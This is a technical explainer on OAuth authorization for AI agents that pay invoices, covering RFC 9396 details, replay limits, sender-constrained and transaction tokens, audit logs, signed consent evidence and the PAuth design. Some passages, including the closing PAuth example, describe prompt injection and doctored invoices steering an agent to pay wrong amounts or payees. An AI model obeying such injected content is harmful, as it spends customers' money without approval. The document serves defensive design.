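| Who can read the payment | anyone who sees the token, unless the server encrypts it | the two servers |
| What the authorization server learns | nothing about later calls | when the client uses the token, and at which API |
| Revocation | the token works until it expires | the next query reveals it |
| Authorization server offline | the API can still check tokens | the API can't check new tokens |

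The token travels in a header, and many web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000 characters. The payment object above takes about 300 characters without spaces, or 400 once the server encodes it for a JWT, so thirty such payments in one token would need about 12,000. In the June version of his draft, Zehavi proposes that the authorization server set a maximum size for the details and leave larger ones out of the JWT. The payment API then has to get them another way, such as introspection.

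The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, prefers opaque tokens with introspection when a token should disclose as little as possible. The agent can read every claim in an ordinary JWT, including the account to debit, which the server may have withheld from the token response. Introspection creates a different privacy risk, because the authorization server can record every use of the token. This matters little when a bank runs both the authorization server and the resource server, but an independent authorization server serving many companies could build a detailed picture of the customer's activities.

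The customer may notice a wrong IBAN half a minute after approving the payment and revoke the approval in the bank's app. If the payment API uses introspection, it finds that the token is inactive and refuses the order. If it checks only the JWT's signature and expiry, the agent can still use a one-hour token for another 59 and a half minutes, or a two-minute token for another minute and a half. An API that caches introspection responses can also accept the revoked token until it repeats the introspection request.

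### Requesting a narrower token

A client with a broad approval can request a narrower token by sending `authorization_details` again when it exchanges an authorization code or a refresh token. The authorization server checks whether the approval covers the new request and returns `invalid_authorization_details` if it doesn't.

In the example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the customer has approved the €123.50 payment together with full access to account information. The client now requests a token that can only list accounts:

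```json
[
  {
    "type": "account_information",
    "actions": ["list_accounts"],
    "locations": ["https://example.com/accounts"]
  }
]
```

The server makes three comparisons:

1. The approval contains an object of the type `account_information`.
2. The approved actions include `list_accounts`.
3. The approved locations include every location in the new request.

The client receives a token that can't read a balance or make a payment. The customer's approval doesn't change, so the client can request a token for the payment later. This is useful when an agent consists of several programs. The program that lists accounts gets the narrow token, and a thief who steals it can't use it to make a payment. However, a compromised client that holds the refresh token can still request everything the customer approved.

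These comparisons work because each value in this API's `actions` list adds a separate right. Lodderstedt and colleagues also describe an API in which `write` includes reading. If a client has approval for `write` in that API and later asks for a token with `read`, the server should issue the token. A server that compared the values literally would refuse because the approval doesn't list `read`. The same request should fail in the API for contacts and photos, where reading and writing are separate rights.

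RFC 9396 has no general method for comparing two sets of details because the JSON alone doesn't determine what the fields mean:

| Approved | Requested | Does the approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| `write` | `read` | yes, if writing includes reading |
| amount `123.50` | amount `100.00` | yes, if the amount is a maximum; no, if it is exact |
| Merchant A's IBAN | no IBAN | no, if a missing IBAN means any payee; yes, if it means the approved one |
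| all accounts except the savings account | all accounts except the savings and joint accounts | yes, although the list of exceptions is longer |

Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that combining fields can change the access a client gets. Suppose the customer approved reading contacts in one object and writing photos in another. A server that pooled all the actions and all the datatypes before comparing them would treat writing contacts as approved too.

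OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) suggests that the authorization server check whether an existing approval covers a new request by reusing the code that processed the original one. A bank could also use the same function in the authorization server and the payment API to decide whether an approval covers a payment. Otherwise, one might treat an approved €123.50 as a maximum and the other as an exact amount.

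### Five orders against one approval

The payment API has to make a similar comparison for every order. Suppose the type's definition makes the amount and the IBAN exact, and the agent uses its token for these orders:

| Order | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| €123.50 to Merchant A's IBAN | the API pays | the order matches the approved amount and IBAN |
| €124.00 to the same IBAN | the API refuses | the type's rule for the amount |
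| €123.50 to another IBAN | the API refuses | the type's rule for the payee |
| the amount written as `123.5` | the API refuses, if it compares strings | RFC 9396's ban on normalizing strings |
| the first order, three times | the API pays €370.50, unless it has a rule of its own | RFC 9396 has no single-use rule |

In the second row, €124.00 exceeds the approved amount, so it doesn't matter whether that amount is exact or a maximum. The distinction would matter for an order of €120.00. In the fourth row, the API could accept `123.5` only if the type's definition made the amount a decimal number in text form and required servers to compare its numeric value. An API that rounded amounts without a rule in the definition might also accept €123.504 or handle an amount in yen incorrectly.

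The definition should also specify which fields limit the payment and which only describe it. For example, the two sample tokens in RFC 9396 have the same IBAN, but the payee's name is "Merchant A" in the JWT and "Merchant123" in the introspection response. This is presumably an editing mistake, but an API that required the name to match would accept an order to "Merchant A" with one token and refuse it with the other. A bank could reasonably let the spelling of the name vary, as long as the IBAN matches. It is less clear whether the invoice reference should have to match, because a wrong reference might cause the merchant to credit the payment to another customer.

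Even the field names may differ between the approval and the order. In the example by Rosomakho and colleagues, the approved payment has `creditorName` and `instructedAmount`, while the agent's order has `recipient` and `amount`. The order also goes to a web address that isn't in the approved `locations`. A general OAuth library can't match each part of the order with the right part of the approval, so the API's developers have to write code that does.

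When an order doesn't match, the API can refuse it with the `insufficient_authorization_details` error that Zehavi proposes, and the agent can then ask the customer to approve €124.00.

### How one approval can pay three times

OAuth clients normally reuse an access token until it expires, and Lodderstedt and colleagues make no exception for payments. An API that only compares each order with the approved details will therefore accept the same order a second or third time, so the bank has to add its own limit on repeat orders.

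An agent can repeat a payment even without an attacker. For example, the connection might fail after the bank has made the transfer but before the agent receives the confirmation. The agent gets an error and tries again. A short token lifetime limits the number of repeats but doesn't prevent them. An agent that retried every five seconds could send 24 orders before a two-minute token expired, for a total of €2,964.

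Marking each token as used isn't enough if the client also has a refresh token, as in the RFC's sample response. The client could use the refresh token to get another access token for the same approval and pay the invoice again. The bank should therefore count payments per approval. It could use the `txn` identifier for this if the authorization server puts the same identifier in every token for that approval. RFC 9396 uses `txn` only to trace a transaction, so the bank has to define the additional rule. For a single payment, it would be simpler not to issue a refresh token.

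If the API just refuses the second order, the agent still can't tell whether the first payment went through, and it may ask the customer for a new approval. The API should instead store the result of the first payment with its `txn` and return that result whenever the same order arrives again. It should record the `txn` before it makes the transfer. Otherwise, if two orders arrive at the same moment, the API could treat the approval as unused both times.

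### The checks in the transaction challenge proposal

The proposal by Rosomakho and colleagues is stricter than RFC 9396. Before the payment API in their example makes the £5,000 payment, it must check the agent's token against the signed challenge it issued:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Issuer: the authorization server named in the challenge issued the token | another server approves the payment |
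| Audience: the token is for this API | the agent uses a token meant for a different company |
| Expiry: the token is still valid | the agent uses an old approval |
| `txn`: the token has the same identifier as the challenge | an approval for one £5,000 payment pays for another |
| Details: they cover the order and are consistent with the challenge | the agent changes the amount or payee |
| Requester: any identity that the challenge requires is present and matches | another agent uses the approval |
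| Prior use: nobody has used the token before, if the API requires single use | the agent pays twice |

The `txn` check prevents a token approved for one payment from being used for another with identical details. Suppose a company owes Example Ltd £5,000 in March and the same amount in April, and the two approvals contain identical details. If the March payment fails and someone keeps the token, a check of the details alone would accept it for the April payment. The `txn` check rejects it because the April payment has a different `txn`, even if the token hasn't expired.

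To make these checks, the API has to store its challenges or be able to reconstruct them. The agent's order in the example contains only an amount, a currency and a recipient, so the API has to use the identifier in the token to find the right challenge. It also has to compare the approved details with both the challenge and the order. If the authorization server approved £6,000 by mistake and the agent ordered £6,000, the approval would match the order but not the challenge, which was for £5,000.

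Rosomakho and colleagues recommend the last check, single use, for high-impact operations and for those that are not idempotent, such as payments. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as when changing a document's title to "Invoice". Because single use is only recommended, an API could follow all the mandatory rules and still accept the same token twice. An API that requires single use must keep a record of the tokens or transaction identifiers it has already accepted.

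### Stolen tokens

The sample token for the £5,000 payment lasts 120 seconds, compared with 3,600 in RFC 9396's sample response. It is useless to an attacker who finds it in a log file the next morning. An attacker who copies it before it expires can still use it. The approved details prevent them from sending the money to their own account, but they could pay the right company at the wrong time or a second time. A stolen token for reading medical records would be worse, because the thief could make exactly the call the patient approved and keep the data.

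A sender-constrained token requires proof that the caller holds a particular key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a method that works in the request itself:

1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests a token, it sends a short signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key. The authorization server links the token to a fingerprint of that key.
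3. For each API call, the client signs a new proof with the call's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The API checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint. It can also refuse a proof whose identifier it has seen before.

A thief who has only the token can't produce a DPoP proof. If the thief also copies a proof, they can't use it for a different address, and the API can detect a second use. But DPoP doesn't stop an agent from paying the same invoice three times, because the genuine client can sign a new proof for each payment.

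The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which contains the amount and the payee. If a compromised proxy between the agent and the bank changed the IBAN, the proof would still be valid. The payment API would catch the change only by comparing the order with the approved details. HTTP Message Signatures, another method in the IETF draft, can also detect the change because the agent signs a hash of the body.

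Mutual TLS uses the encrypted connection instead. In TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching key. The authorization server links the token to the client's certificate, and the API accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. Kasselman and colleagues point out that this often fails behind proxies, gateways and load balancers, which end the agent's connection and open a new one. The payment API then receives the gateway's connection and has to rely on the gateway to check the agent's certificate or forward it. They consider authentication within the request more robust in such cases.

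In a transaction challenge, the client obtains the token and then gives it to the agent, who can't use it if the authorization server has linked it to the client's key. The client could share its key with the agent, which would weaken the protection, or sign a proof for the agent's one order. The authorization server could instead link the token to the agent's key from the start. Rosomakho and colleagues don't settle who should hold the key.

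### How the limits travel inside the bank

The payment API may consist of many programs, such as one that receives the order, another that screens it for fraud, and a third that makes the transfer. If the first passes the access token to the others, each copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. The IETF draft describes an attacker who finds a token in a log or a crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. The draft also advises against tools forwarding an agent's token to the services behind them.

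Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a separate token for use inside an organization. Their OAuth working group draft (version 11, July 2026) expires on 31 January 2027. For the invoice, the process could go like this:

1. The agent sends its order and access token to the bank's gateway.
2. The gateway checks the token and compares the order with the approved details.
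3. The gateway sends the access token and the payment's particulars to the bank's transaction token service.
4. The service issues a signed transaction token. A claim called `tctx` contains the amount of €123.50 and Merchant A's IBAN.
5. Each internal program checks the signature, the expiry time and that the token belongs to this bank's systems. If it calls another program, it passes the token on unchanged.

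A compromised fraud screening program can send the transfer program a request for €1,235.00, but it can't change the signed amount of €123.50 in the transaction token. The transfer program can compare the two amounts to detect the difference, or ignore the request's amount and use the signed one. An attacker also can't use a stolen transaction token at the bank's public API, because programs must not accept it as an access token.

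The token should last a few minutes at most. In the draft's example, the token for a customer's purchase of 100 Microsoft shares lasts six minutes. If a program needs a replacement token, the service may reduce what the token permits but never expand it.

The transaction token service can sign particulars that don't match the approval, because the gateway supplies them, normally from the agent's order. If the gateway skips step 2 and the agent has ordered €1,235.00, the service may sign that amount, and every later program will accept the token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the service to ensure that the new token's scope is no broader than the old one's, but a scope doesn't include an amount. The bank should have the service compare the particulars with `authorization_details` as well.

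The scope rule causes another problem for a token that contains `authorization_details` but no scope, because the service must reject a request if it can't determine the original token's scope. The bank therefore has to define which internal scope corresponds to an approved payment, for instance `transfer.single`.

Transaction tokens don't stop the agent from paying three times either. An internal program can store each token's `txn` and refuse a second use, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several copies of the program run without shared memory. If the agent sends its order three times, the service might also treat the orders as three transactions and give each a new identifier, so the gateway has to detect the repetition from the original access token.

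A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. If the bank uses an outside company to process transfers, that company can't accept the bank's transaction token. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens*, an individual IETF proposal from July 2026, is meant to carry the token's information across that boundary. The outside company would still have to enforce the limit in its own systems.

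### When a server ignores the details

A customer can't see whether the payment API checks an order against the approved details. The consent screen shows €123.50 and Merchant A, the authorization server puts both into the token, and the agent orders the payment. If the agent orders what the customer approved, the result is the same with or without this check, so a missing check becomes visible only when an order differs from the approval.

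Standard OAuth software can check a token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope, but these checks would all pass even if the agent used the token to pay an attacker. The bank has to write its own code to compare the requested payment with the approved one, and this step is easy to omit. Rosomakho and colleagues warn that, without it, a token for one operation could authorize a different one.

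The consequences depend on where the check is missing:

| Who ignores the details | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The authorization server leaves them out of the token and provides no other way to get them | the payment API must refuse the payment or make it without a limit |
| The gateway checks only the scope | the token works for any payment from the account |
| The transaction token service copies the order without comparing it | internal programs receive a signed but unapproved amount |
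| The transfer program uses the amount in the internal request | another compromised program can change the payment |

If the authorization server leaves large `authorization_details` objects out of JWTs, a JWT without the claim may mean either that there were no details or that they were too large to include. Zehavi recommends that the payment API try introspection in that case, and refuse the order if the details are still missing. An API that took the missing claim to mean "no restrictions" would ignore the limits in the most detailed approvals.

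Leaving the scope out of a token that has `authorization_details` can make mistakes less dangerous. Suppose the bank has an older payment program that accepts any token with the scope `payments`. If the authorization server includes this scope in the €123.50 token, the old program will accept it for a payment of any size. If the token has only `authorization_details`, the program will reject it because the scope is missing. The customer's invoice goes unpaid until someone fixes the program, but the agent can't exceed the approval. This is another reason to follow RFC 9396's recommendation that each API use either scopes or `authorization_details`, but not both.

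The bank can test enforcement by sending the five orders from the earlier table with a real token for €123.50. A test with only the approved payment would succeed even if every server ignored the details. The bank should also send altered amounts directly to the internal programs, because a correct gateway would otherwise block those requests before the programs had to check them.

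## What the audit record can show

Three weeks after the agent paid Merchant A's invoice, the customer finds the €123.50 payment on a statement and tells the bank, "I never approved this." A bank auditor has to find out whether that is true, using only what the servers logged at the time.

### A log that holds only a scope

If the bank uses plain scopes, its log for 7 October 2026 might look like this (times in UTC):

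```
11:59:48  consent  user=24400320  client=assistant-app  scope=payments
12:00:00  token    user=24400320  client=assistant-app  scope=payments
12:00:05  call     client=assistant-app  POST /payments  status=201
```

The auditor can establish that someone logged in as the customer and allowed the assistant to make payments, and that the assistant then successfully ordered one. The bank's account records show the amount and the payee, but nothing connects these details to the consent. The 11:59:48 entry would look the same if the assistant had then paid €1,235.00 to a stranger.

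The customer may well be telling the truth, since they could have connected the assistant without hearing of this payment. The bank can reply that permission to make payments covers this payment. The log is consistent with both claims. If the agent had used an API key shared with other programs, the auditor couldn't even tell which program sent the order.

For a long time, OAuth servers had little else to record. *Audit in OAuth 2.0* (Tsitkov, 2015) proposed guidelines for audit logs and listed scopes, permissions and policies among the data of interest. The draft expired the same year, long before RFC 9396 was published.

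### A log that holds the details

Now suppose the bank uses `authorization_details` and logs what the client requested, what the customer granted and what the payment API executed:

| Time | Logged by | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58:40 | authorization server | request | the assistant asks to pay €123.50 to Merchant A, DE02100100109307118603 |
| 11:59:48 | authorization server | approval | user 24400320 confirms the same payment with a fingerprint |
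| 12:00:00 | authorization server | token | valid until 12:02:00 |
| 12:00:05 | payment API | order | €123.50 to DE02100100109307118603, paid |

Every entry also has the transaction identifier (`txn`) `8b4729cc-32e4-4370-8cf0-5796154d1296`, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which approval belongs to which payment.

A customer who says "I never approved this" may mean that they only connected the assistant, or that they approved a different amount or payee. The approval entry in this log contradicts the first claim. The log also contradicts the second, unless the screen displayed something other than what the server recorded.

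The customer might mean that someone else pressed the button. The log identifies an account and an authentication method, but not a person. Without the fingerprint, a browser agent working in the customer's session, like those in Hossen's tests, could have left the same entry.

Or the customer might have approved the payment and learned later that the invoice was doctored. The log can't show that an account number is false, but it does show that the number was already in the agent's request at 11:58:40, so no one changed it after the approval. The auditor can then look at the agent and the invoice.

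### Comparing the entries automatically

A program can group the log entries by `txn` and check each payment. It tests whether the request covers the approval, whether the approval covers the order, and how often the API paid:

| Requested | Granted | Executed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| €123.50 | €123.50 | €123.50, once | no discrepancy |
| €123.50 | €123.50 | €1,235.00 | the payment API didn't enforce the approval |
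| €123.50 | €1,235.00 | €1,235.00 | the authorization server granted more than the client requested |
| €123.50 | €123.50 | €123.50, twice | the payment API accepted a repeated order |
| nothing | nothing | €123.50 | the API paid without an approval |

With the scope log, the same program could only check whether `payments` permits a payment. Every row but the last would pass.

The bank can run this comparison every night on all payments instead of waiting for complaints. It would also catch a payment API that ignores the authorization details.

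The comparison has two weak points. First, the payment API has to log the order it carried out. If a developer instead fills the "executed" field by copying the approved details from the token, the two will always match. Second, if the audit program reuses the API's function for comparing orders with approvals, it repeats any mistake in that function, so a separately written function is safer.

### The minimum audit fields

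Kasselman and colleagues list what every audit event must contain in version 02 of their draft (June 2026). For the invoice, the entries could be:

| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | the assistant's verified identifier |
| The user or system that delegated the task, if there is one | user 24400320 |
| Resource or tool | `https://example.com/payments` |
| Action requested and authorization decision | pay €123.50 to the IBAN; allowed |
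| Time, and an identifier that links related entries | 12:00:05, with the `txn` |
| Security or risk assessment that influenced the decision | the agent runs an approved software version |
| Later revocations or countermeasures, and their cause | the customer revoked access after a complaint |

Kasselman (2026) and co-authors kept this list in version 03.

A bank could fill in all seven fields and still be unable to resolve the dispute. The "action requested" might be "create a payment", without an amount. The list has no separate field for the details the customer granted, the text they saw, or whether the payment went through. The draft covers all kinds of agents, which may explain why the list is so general, but a bank should add these missing fields.

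Kasselman and colleagues also require the records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes are detectable. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the approved amount in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside the bank.

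### A signed record of what the customer saw

A signed token that contains the details of the approved payment is some evidence of the approval. The IETF (2026) draft on transaction challenges describes the agent's access token as evidence that the operation was authorized. But the token doesn't contain the sentence the customer saw on screen or show how the customer confirmed the payment.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a record of both. The proposal is an individual draft (version 01, June 2026) that expires on 25 December 2026, and its lead authors also proposed the `rego_policy` type. For the invoice, it would work like this:

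1. The client adds a second object to its request, next to the payment. It contains only `"type": "authorization_evidence"`.
2. The authorization server shows the customer the payment and records the exact text as `displayed_content`.
3. When the customer confirms, the server records how they did so in `user_action` and when in `timestamp`.
4. The server gives the record a unique `id` and signs it.
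5. The server adds the record to the client's object, a case of enrichment, and includes it in the access token and the token response.

The completed object could look like this, with a shortened signature:

```json
{
  "type": "authorization_evidence",
  "evidence": {
    "id": "urn:uuid:3c9e1b52-6f0a-4d7e-9b18-52e7a4c06d31",
    "user_confirmation": {
      "displayed_content": "Pay €123.50 to Merchant A, DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03",
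      "user_action": "biometric_confirmation",
      "timestamp": 1791374388
    },
    "as_signature": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9..MEUCIQDx...",
    "audit_trail": { "semantic_expansion_level": "low" }
  }
}
```

The timestamp counts seconds since the start of 1970 and stands for 11:59:48 on 7 October.

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but programs can write the same JSON object with different spacing or a different order of fields. The server therefore copies the `id` and the `user_confirmation` into a new object and puts it into a standard form, called canonical JSON, that has no optional spaces and sorts the fields by name:

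```
{"id":"urn:uuid:3c9e1b52-6f0a-4d7e-9b18-52e7a4c06d31","user_confirmation":{"displayed_content":"Pay €123.50 to Merchant A, DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03","timestamp":1791374388,"user_action":"biometric_confirmation"}}
```

The server signs this line with its private key. A signed message in this format normally has a header, the content and the signature, separated by dots. This one is a detached signature, which leaves out the content because the record already contains it, so `as_signature` has two dots in a row.

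In November, the auditor rebuilds the line from the stored record and checks the signature with the server's public key from October. If anyone has changed €123.50 to €1,235.00 in the displayed text, the check fails. Liu and colleagues require servers to change their signing keys periodically, so the bank has to archive the old public keys.

The draft defines a confirmation as an explicit action by the user, but its recommended values for the `user_action` field include `implicit_consent` alongside `button_click`, `pin_entry` and `hardware_key`. A record with the value `implicit_consent` would be weak evidence against a customer who denies having done anything.

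### How far the agent interpreted the request

The optional field `semantic_expansion_level` records how much the system added to what the user said. Liu and colleagues define four levels:

| Level | What the user said | What the system added |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | "transfer $100 to account X" | nothing |
| `low` | "add to cart" | a quantity of 1 and the saved shipping address |
| `medium` | "buy cheap headphones" | a price limit of $50 and a product category |
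| `high` | "plan my trip to Tokyo" | separate flight, hotel and itinerary tasks |

The audit record could help in a dispute over a vague instruction. If a customer who asked for cheap headphones complains about a $49 pair, the record shows that the system set the $50 limit. The customer still approved that limit if it was on the screen.

"Pay Merchant A's invoice" doesn't fit the scale well. The user named neither the amount nor the IBAN, so the level isn't `none`. The agent didn't interpret a vague word or plan several steps, so an implementer would probably choose `low`. But the agent may have copied the IBAN from a doctored invoice. For this payment, an auditor would learn more from a field that named the source of each value, such as "IBAN: from the invoice".

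The authorization server doesn't normally see the conversation between the customer and the agent, so it would have to rely on the client to report the level. A client that has misread the instruction is unlikely to report the level accurately.

The optional `proposal_ref` field points to the agent's request as it was before the server or the customer narrowed it. An auditor could use it to compare the requested details with the granted ones, but the draft defines no way to retrieve the request, so in practice the auditor has to ask whoever runs the authorization server for it.

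### What the signature covers

The signature inside the record covers only the `id` and the `user_confirmation`. It doesn't cover the `payment_initiation` object next to the record or the level of interpretation. If the access token is a signed JWT, the token's own signature covers all of them together.

Suppose a faulty renderer displays €123.50 while the server grants €1,235.00. Both signatures are valid, because the server did display one amount and grant the other. An auditor with the full token can see that the amounts differ and prove that the authorization server made the mistake, but an auditor with only the evidence record sees a valid approval of €123.50 and can't tell what the token allowed.

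An opaque token has no outer signature. The payment API fetches the record and the payment details from the authorization server over an encrypted connection, which protects them in transit but leaves no proof that can be checked later. The link between the displayed text and the payment then depends on the two servers' logs.

A bank could strengthen the link by putting the `txn` and a hash of the granted details inside `user_confirmation`, because the signature covers that whole object. Other organizations would need to know what the extra fields mean before they could check them.

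The sample token in the draft shows how much the displayed text and the actual permission can differ even without a fault. The text is "Add items under $50 to cart", but the token is valid for more than 13 hours after the server issues it. A user who expected the agent to fill the cart once, right away, could fairly say that they never agreed to let it add items hours later.

A string also can't show what the screen looked like. The IBAN may have been in tiny print or below the visible part of the page. The server records the text it sent, so if malware on the customer's phone displayed a different payee, as the altered interface did to Bybit's signers, the record still contains the correct one.

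Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a working service that records more of the prompt. A company sends Truora text, images and files in `authorization_details`, and a reviewer approves or denies the request on their own device. Truora then computes a hash over the title, every content block (including fingerprints of the files), and any form the reviewer had to complete. The company stores this `prompt_checksum` as proof of what the reviewer approved.

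The hash is useful only if somebody also keeps the prompt and the files, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash. Truora doesn't sign the message that reports the decision. The message contains a secret that shows the company it came from Truora, but the secret wouldn't prove this to an outsider, because the company chose it.

Truora's format also makes the automatic comparison harder, because the prompt is free text and has no amount field that a program could compare with a payment. If the company also requests scopes, the token gets those scopes. The record would then show in detail what the reviewer read, alongside a permission as broad as `payments`.

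The optional form can add a justification in the reviewer's own words, which is harder to explain away than a click. In Truora's example, the reviewer of a change to a production system must write a justification of at least ten characters and confirm that someone tested the rollback plan.

### A bank as its own witness

Liu and colleagues concede that the record doesn't independently prove that the user consented. The authorization server controls both the consent screen and the signing key, so a dishonest or compromised server could fabricate a complete record with a valid signature.

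How much this matters depends on who is in the dispute. If the customer and the bank agree about the approval and blame the company behind the agent, neither has much reason to suspect the record. But in the dispute over the €123.50, the bank would have to bear the loss if the customer is right, and because it runs the authorization server, it could have written the record the day before presenting it. The hash deposited outside the bank shows that the record existed in October, but not that the customer ever saw the prompt.

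For stronger proof, Liu and colleagues recommend adding signatures by the user or independent auditing of consent. With a user signature, the customer's phone signs the amount and the IBAN with a key that the bank can't read, so the bank can check the signature but not produce it. A banking app that signs payments for dynamic linking may already do most of this. (Some payment protocols for agents also have users sign mandates.)

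User signatures require each customer to register a key, and the bank has to replace that key when the customer loses their phone. A bank that could register a new key without the customer's help could also forge an approval. The bank usually supplies the app that displays the payment, so the customer still has to trust that the app signs what it displays. If malware tricks the phone into signing, the signature can also become strong evidence against an honest customer.

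An independent auditor could take part in the approval itself, for example by showing the prompt and recording the answer. The bank and the customer would then have a witness with no stake in the payment. But the auditor would learn about every payment, charge a fee, and delay approvals whenever its server was offline. Using an auditor may be reasonable for a company's £5,000 transfers. For a €123.50 invoice, the bank might find it cheaper to refund the occasional disputed payment.

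### An earlier design with more data

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, describe a larger framework from which much of the evidence record seems to come. Version 02 of that individual draft, dated March 2026, expired on 17 September. In it, the agent proposes a policy written in Rego, and the authorization server displays a readable version to the user. After the approval, the server registers the policy and issues a token:

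| | Evidence draft (June 2026) | Agent operation draft (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the token says about the permission | the granted details, or a link to a policy | a policy identifier, such as `opa-policy-789` |
| Record of the approval | text, action and time | the same, plus the session and a device fingerprint |
| Record of the consent screen | only its text | also the version of the interface |
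| Delegation to another agent | an optional reference to an earlier record | a chain of entries, each signed by the authorization server |

An auditor could use the version number to run the old consent screen again and look at it. The draft's example also records when the user acknowledged the request, 15 seconds before the confirmation. A gap of half a second between the two would suggest that the user didn't read the text.

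An auditor cannot interpret a policy identifier such as `opa-policy-789` without the authorization server's archive, so the bank would have to preserve every version of every policy.

The sample policy also differs from the text on the screen. The text allows "items under $50", while the policy allows any transaction up to and including $50.00 and doesn't mention a cart. The policy would allow a headset at exactly $50.00, although the user didn't agree to it. With a payment object, a bank can generate the screen text from the same fields it enforces, which makes such differences less likely.

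*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the evidence record with policies and delegation. It is a new individual draft from July (version 00) and expires on 7 January 2027.

### Detailed logs and privacy

The log used to resolve the dispute also shows whom the customer pays, how much, and when. If an agent reads medical records, the approval text alone could reveal a diagnosis. The device fingerprint in the older draft makes it harder for someone to deny an approval, but it also makes that person easier to track across services.

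Kasselman and colleagues advise resource servers to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. This protects the customer's data and prevents a thief from copying a working token out of a log. But if the token is a JWT, its signature ties the displayed text to the approved payment. If every server kept only a hash, nobody could check that signature in November.

The bank can satisfy both needs if the authorization server keeps one copy of the token in an encrypted archive and makes that copy readable only after the token expires, when nobody can use it to pay. The payment API keeps a hash of the token. In a dispute, the auditor uses the hash to confirm that the archived copy is the token the agent presented.

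The evidence record creates a harder problem because it puts the exact displayed text in the token. The email type replaced the agent's message to Merchant A with a hash, but the evidence record would put the message back in the token, where the agent and the resource server can read it. A three-page email would also make the token too long for many web servers.

The payment API gains little from the text because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it usually can't check what the customer saw. The token would only need to contain the record's `id` if the authorization server stored the record. The token's signature would then link the `id` to the payment, and the signature in the record would link the same `id` to the text. The current draft doesn't allow this for JWTs because it requires the server to include the evidence in the token.

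Liu and colleagues recommend that the payment API's own log record the evidence `id`, the time of the confirmation, the operation, its outcome and a summary of the displayed text. A summary such as "one payment, new payee" would be enough for support staff to answer most questions. Only an auditor with a reason to investigate would need the full text.

Tamper-evident logs also make deletion difficult. The bank may have to erase a customer's data after some years, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by keeping the personal data in a separate store and putting only hashes in the chain. The input to each hash should include a random value that the bank deletes along with the data, so nobody can recover the payment details by hashing likely payees and amounts.

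## Tasks with many steps or amounts not known in advance

The €123.50 invoice suits `authorization_details` well because the agent knows the amount and the payee before it asks for approval. Other tasks fit less well. Suppose a customer with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account tells an agent, "If my card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The agent has to get the balance from Citi first, so nobody knows the payment amount when the customer gives the instruction.

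The agent could ask for approval once it has worked out the amount. The customer would have to be reachable at that moment, look up the balance and divide it by four to check the figure. A longer task would need many such prompts, some of them about intermediate values that the customer never mentioned. Sharma and colleagues consider this the main argument against approving each action. They expect people asked to approve a stream of low-level calls to switch on automatic approval, as many of Anthropic's users did. They think RFC 9396 doesn't help, because it amounts to confirming every call in a task with many steps.

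### Several known actions in one request

That criticism is too strong for tasks whose values the agent already knows. An agent with three invoices to pay can put three payment objects in one `authorization_details` array, and the customer can approve them all on one screen. Sharma and colleagues assume that each call needs a separate scope, but the RFC doesn't require this. They also object that the RFC relies on bearer tokens, although an authorization server can put the same details in a sender-constrained token.

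RFC 9396 has no concept of a task. If a client requests three payments as three objects in the `authorization_details` array, it can't specify that the second payment depends on the first unless the authorization details type has a field for such conditions.

Approving a batch also creates problems of its own:

- On a screen with 20 invoices, a wrong account number in line 14 is easier to miss than it would be alone. The bank could move payees with unfamiliar accounts to the top and let the customer untick them.
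- A bank that allows one payment per transaction identifier would pay the first invoice and refuse the other two. It has to count payments per object instead.
- The approval has to last until the agent makes the final payment, which gives a thief more time to use a stolen token.
- A request goes to one authorization server. If the agent books a flight with one company and a hotel with another, each company's server will normally ask separately.

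Values that the agent computes later are the remaining gap. RFC 9396 doesn't require an exact amount, so a type could have a field for "a quarter of the card balance". If the card and the account were at the same bank, the payment API could look up the balance and calculate the amount. In the example, Chase needs a figure that only Citi has, and can't rely on the agent to report it correctly.

### How PAuth checks a computed amount

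Sharma and colleagues proposed PAuth for this problem in March 2026. The customer reviews and signs the text of the task, and that signature approves every call the task requires. For the card payment, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase, along with descriptions of the calls that both servers offer.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program that gets the balance, compares it with $1,000 and transfers a quarter of it. Chase never runs this program.
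3. Ordinary software at Chase extracts the parts that affect Chase's own call. The result, called a slice, describes a transfer to the customer's Citi card of a quarter of the balance Citi reports, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed message that contains the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent orders a transfer of $300 and attaches the envelope.
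6. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the order.

In the example by Sharma and colleagues, a prompt injection makes the agent order a payment of $301, and then one of $300 to someone called John. Chase asks the customer about each order, showing the amount and the payee, instead of accepting it automatically. It accepts the correct $300 payment without asking.

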